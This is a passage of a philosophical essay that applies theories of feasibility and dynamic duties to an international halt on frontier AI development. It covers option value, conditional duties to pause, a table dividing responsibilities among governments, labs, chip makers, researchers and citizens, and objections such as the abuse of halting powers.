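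The value of keeping the option depends on learning in time, though. Yudkowsky and Soares expect warnings to be misleading, so for them q is small even though they are nearly certain that a halt is right. They want to stop now because an option is worth little to people who don't expect to learn when to use it. The option-value argument is strongest for people who are unsure about the danger but fairly confident that evidence will settle the question before it is too late.

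Gilabert suggests that when people can't put numbers on the outcomes and the stakes are extremely high, it may be appropriate to use a "maximin" rule, choosing the path whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't help much here because preparations can fail, so the worst outcome is extinction with or without them. Rough guesses about the odds seem more useful.

### Trying, approximating and doing one's part

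Southwood and Wiens discuss three other kinds of duty that can apply when success is doubtful, and each requires something different of a lab or a government.

Poor odds don't remove a duty to try. Southwood and Wiens understand trying as involving an intention to give yourself at least some chance of success, so trying makes no sense once you know you have none. We don't know that about a halt. MIRI says the political will for one doesn't exist, but it doesn't say that nobody could create it, so a government that thinks a halt would be right can't use poor odds as an excuse not to try.

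A duty to approximate is a duty to achieve something feasible that is similar enough to the goal. If the speed limit is 60 kilometres per hour, driving at 65 is similar enough but driving at 150 is not. A halt that covered every country able to host frontier development would approximate a worldwide halt very closely. The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying out would not come close, since the AI Futures Project expects it to delay AI by a few weeks at most. Someone who approximates a goal may also have given up on the goal itself, so a company's support for pacing is no evidence that it would support a halt.

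Doing your part means doing something that would help achieve an outcome if others did theirs. Whether you have a duty to do it often depends on whether they will. If they won't, your effort can be pointless, as when you mix paint for a house no one will paint, or harmful, as when one surgeon cuts and no other arrives to stitch.

Anthropic's reason for not pausing on its own fits this account. A pause would achieve little if rivals ignored it, like the mixed paint, and would do harm if it put the least careful lab in front, like the cut without the stitches. So Anthropic probably has no unconditional duty to pause for long by itself, though a lab with a comfortable lead could still slow down somewhat.

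A conditional duty to pause also lets every lab race without violating it, since each must pause only if the others do. Anthropic's argument doesn't resolve this problem. Southwood and Wiens allow that people in this position may share a collective duty, and that each may have a dynamic duty to foster the missing cooperation. A lab can't make its rivals pause, but it can say exactly what would make it pause, agree to let them check that it has, and support a law that would bind them all.

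Gilabert gives similar advice about poverty. When other Canadians don't do their fair share, a conscientious Canadian can give anyway, and can also campaign for the government to raise foreign aid from about 0.3 percent of national income to the 0.7 percent it has pledged. The advice to campaign applies easily to AI. The advice to give anyway is harder to apply, because a donation helps someone even if the neighbours don't donate, while a lone pause may not help at all.

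### Who would have to do what

Sorting the possible steps by whether they depend on other people gives a rough division of labour:

| Who | Worth doing whatever others do | Worth doing mainly if others join |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Fund inspection tools; track chips at home; set up hotlines; pass laws that allow limits on AI progress | Stop frontier development at home |
| Labs | Admit outside evaluators; guard model weights; publish what would make them pause | Pause |
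| Chip makers | Record who buys their chips; design chips that inspectors can check | Sell only to monitored sites |
| Researchers | Work on ways to check compliance; report dangerous incidents | Refuse frontier work |
| Citizens | Press legislators; vote on the issue | Boycott labs that refuse to take part |

Governments have the greatest duties because they have the most power, including the power to move items from the right-hand column to the middle one. If a single chip maker turned customers away, most would go to a competitor, but a legal requirement would remove that problem. Chip makers are still unusually easy to hold responsible because there are so few of them. A checkable chip takes years to design, so if they start only when a government asks, the chip may come too late.

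Researchers have the hardest choice. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026). He wrote that he had long minimised colleagues' warnings, believing what let him continue the work he loved and telling himself that others would fix any serious problem in time. He now wants the people at frontier labs who care most about safety to leave.

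Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio had told governments that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. Five days after the letter, he and Geoffrey Hinton were among some 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

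Safety researchers can defend staying at the labs with much the same argument that Anthropic makes about pausing. If the most careful people leave, the labs will replace them with less careful ones and build the same models. On this argument, one resignation is effective only if many others resign too. Researchers who stay can also speak out. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, senior colleagues who remained there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

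This answer is weaker for people who can do something useful elsewhere. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains Benton's move to METR, the independent evaluator, and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Checking the labs from outside is worth doing however many colleagues follow, and a halt would need people who know how to do it. But METR depends on the labs for access, which they presumably grant more readily when some of their staff want it there. The stronger reading of Bengio's letter is that researchers should ask whether they believe in staying because it works or because they love the job.

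### Agents who expect to fail

Celeste faces a similar question. She could achieve more than her less talented successor, Delia, but fears that more years in power will corrupt her.

Gilabert feels pulled both ways. From Celeste's own point of view, she is free to resist corruption, and treating herself like a stone falling off a cliff seems inaccurate and evasive. But from the outside, she has known weaknesses that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The conflict would be much milder if she could get the result by pressing a button, but a party leader's work takes years, and her will could weaken many times along the way.

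A lab that says it must stay at the frontier because it is more careful than its rivals is in Celeste's position. It may be right about what it could do at its best. But if Benton is right that competition pushes every company to neglect safety, the lab should ask what it will probably do, and whether slower institutions with less to gain would serve its aims better.

Governments face this problem with the halt itself, because a halt lasting decades would require leaders to keep resisting the temptation to restart. Gilabert thinks that even if Celeste steps down because she expects to fail, she should regret what she is giving up, try to strengthen her resolve, and work to change party rules so that they discourage corruption. He also says that people accept enforceable laws partly to give themselves an extra reason to do what they already have moral reason to do. For a government, the equivalent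 would be a halt that is hard to leave, such as the one in the MIRI draft. A government that expects to fail at a voluntary pause therefore has a reason to negotiate a binding one.

### Four objections

Governments and companies can make decisions, so they can have a duty to keep a halt feasible. This answers the objection that the duty belongs to nobody in particular because humanity as a whole can't make decisions and so can't have duties. The middle column of the table lists things each government or company could start alone. The theory doesn't determine how large each one's share should be. If five governments could each pay for the inspection tools, each has an excuse to wait for the others. It seems reasonable for whoever can act most cheaply to go first, but this is a rule of thumb, and none of them has agreed to it.

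Another objection is that the duty asks too much. Southwood and Wiens accept that nobody has a duty that would be unduly burdensome. The objection has little force against preparing for a halt, because hotlines, chip records and research on inspection would cost governments very little, but it has more force against the halt itself. In the Oxfam example, there is no duty to donate while the donation is too expensive, and a halt gets more expensive as more pensions and public services come to depend on growth in AI. A halt could therefore become too expensive to be a duty even if governments could still carry it out. To prevent that, governments' preparations would have to include ways to keep a halt affordable, such as plans to support the people whose savings or jobs it would hit.

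However, not every loss counts equally. Gilabert accepts a critic's point that people make no real moral sacrifice when they give up something they weren't entitled to, although their resistance still makes a policy less feasible. It is debatable whether investors are entitled to profits from a technology that endangers others. A patient who would have received a better drug more clearly makes a real sacrifice.

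Nobody knows which preparations will work, since a tool may be out of date by the time it is finished. Gilabert replies that ignorance is a soft constraint, and that agents can have a dynamic duty to reduce it through research. He adds that doing nothing is uncertain too, since nobody can be sure how long the status quo will last or how much harm it will do. This is persuasive, but it justifies research more clearly than it justifies any particular tool. Steps that help in many scenarios, such as recording chip sales, are safer choices than steps that depend on one forecast.

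The most serious objection is that a government could use the power to halt AI against its opponents or competitors, a danger that MIRI's researchers admit. Gilabert's cautions apply here. Accepting a setback now for greater progress later may be unacceptable if it violates people's rights, and an intermediate stage may become entrenched and never lead to the intended one.

The formula for option value can account for this. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that building the means to halt adds a 1 percent chance that a government uses them to entrench itself, and that this would be half as bad as the disaster a halt would prevent. The expected harm is then 0.5 percent of V, which is well below the 1.8 percent gain if q is 10 percent but well above the 0.18 percent gain if q is 1 percent. The two are equal when q is a little under 3 percent. So the objection should persuade people who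 think a halt will almost certainly never be needed, and people who trust governments much less than these numbers assume. It should also influence how the means to halt are designed. Gilabert argues that the people who will live with the results of a political change should help to decide it. A system with published rules, independent courts and several governments monitoring one another would also be harder to abuse than one controlled by a single agency.

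### After the option is gone

Dynamic duties lapse when people can neither achieve an outcome now nor bring about circumstances in which they could. Duties to try lapse too. Southwood and Wiens hold that this happens when the chance of success reaches zero, even if nobody has noticed. People would probably keep trying for a while after a halt had become impossible, and they could hardly be blamed for it.

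Southwood and Wiens think one kind of duty can remain. In their example, a repressive regime will stone a woman to death for adultery in 12 hours. The regime will not relent, and it would execute her immediately if anyone attempted a rescue. They argue that outsiders may still have a duty to protest and lobby for her release. They call this devoting oneself to an outcome, which means valuing it and, because of its value, acting in ways that would help to achieve it if conditions were better. Holding a vigil would not be enough, because it wouldn't help to save her even under better conditions.

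This works only when people should honour the value at stake, as they should honour the woman's status as a person. There are some values that people should mainly promote, by bringing about as much of them as possible. If ending factory farming is hopeless, someone who cares about animal suffering can reduce it in other ways and has no duty to stay devoted to ending factory farming.

Most people who want a halt want it because it would save lives, which puts it closer to the factory farming case. If a halt became impossible, they would have reason to turn to whatever still lowered the risk, such as better ways of controlling AI. But some also object that companies are failing to respect people by exposing them to a risk of death without asking. For those who hold this objection, continuing to demand a halt might be the only way to honour the respect they think people are owed. Even so, the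 duty could be outweighed. If demanding an impossible halt used up the support for a smaller safeguard, Southwood and Wiens's reasoning would favour the safeguard, though the people who gave up the larger demand would still owe an explanation to those left at risk.

Tremblay D'Ettorre takes a broader view in *Doing Our Best*, a work on climate justice, arguing that people can have a duty to pursue infeasible goals such as keeping warming below 1.5°C. The work offers three guidelines: people can try to make the goal feasible later, keep it as an ideal because striving for it may bring about other good things, or accept that the situation may be hopeless and do their best to reduce suffering anyway. The first is a dynamic duty. Tremblay D'Ettorre leaves open whether all three are compatible.

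The argument is less radical than it sounds, because "infeasible" here means highly unlikely, not impossible. A duty to try would cover most goals that are infeasible in this sense. Tremblay D'Ettorre also defends binding oneself to infeasible goals on the ground that it develops good moral habits. Southwood and Wiens would probably reject that reason. If you know you will miss a deadline, you can't rationally intend to meet it just because intending to would make you less late. Improving your character seems to be the same kind of reason for pursuing an infeasible goal.

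The climate case does raise a difficulty that a halt shares. Tremblay D'Ettorre draws on the philosopher Kyle Whyte, who describes two bad options for powerful governments. They could cut emissions quickly and override Indigenous peoples again, or they could first repair relations of trust and consent and miss the target. Whyte thinks they must work on cutting emissions and repairing relations at the same time. Washington and Beijing could face a similar choice between quickly imposing a halt on the rest of the world and winning its consent while the means of enforcement erode.

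If governments miss the chance to halt AI at one level but could still halt it safely at a higher one, they can have a new dynamic duty to make that later halt possible.
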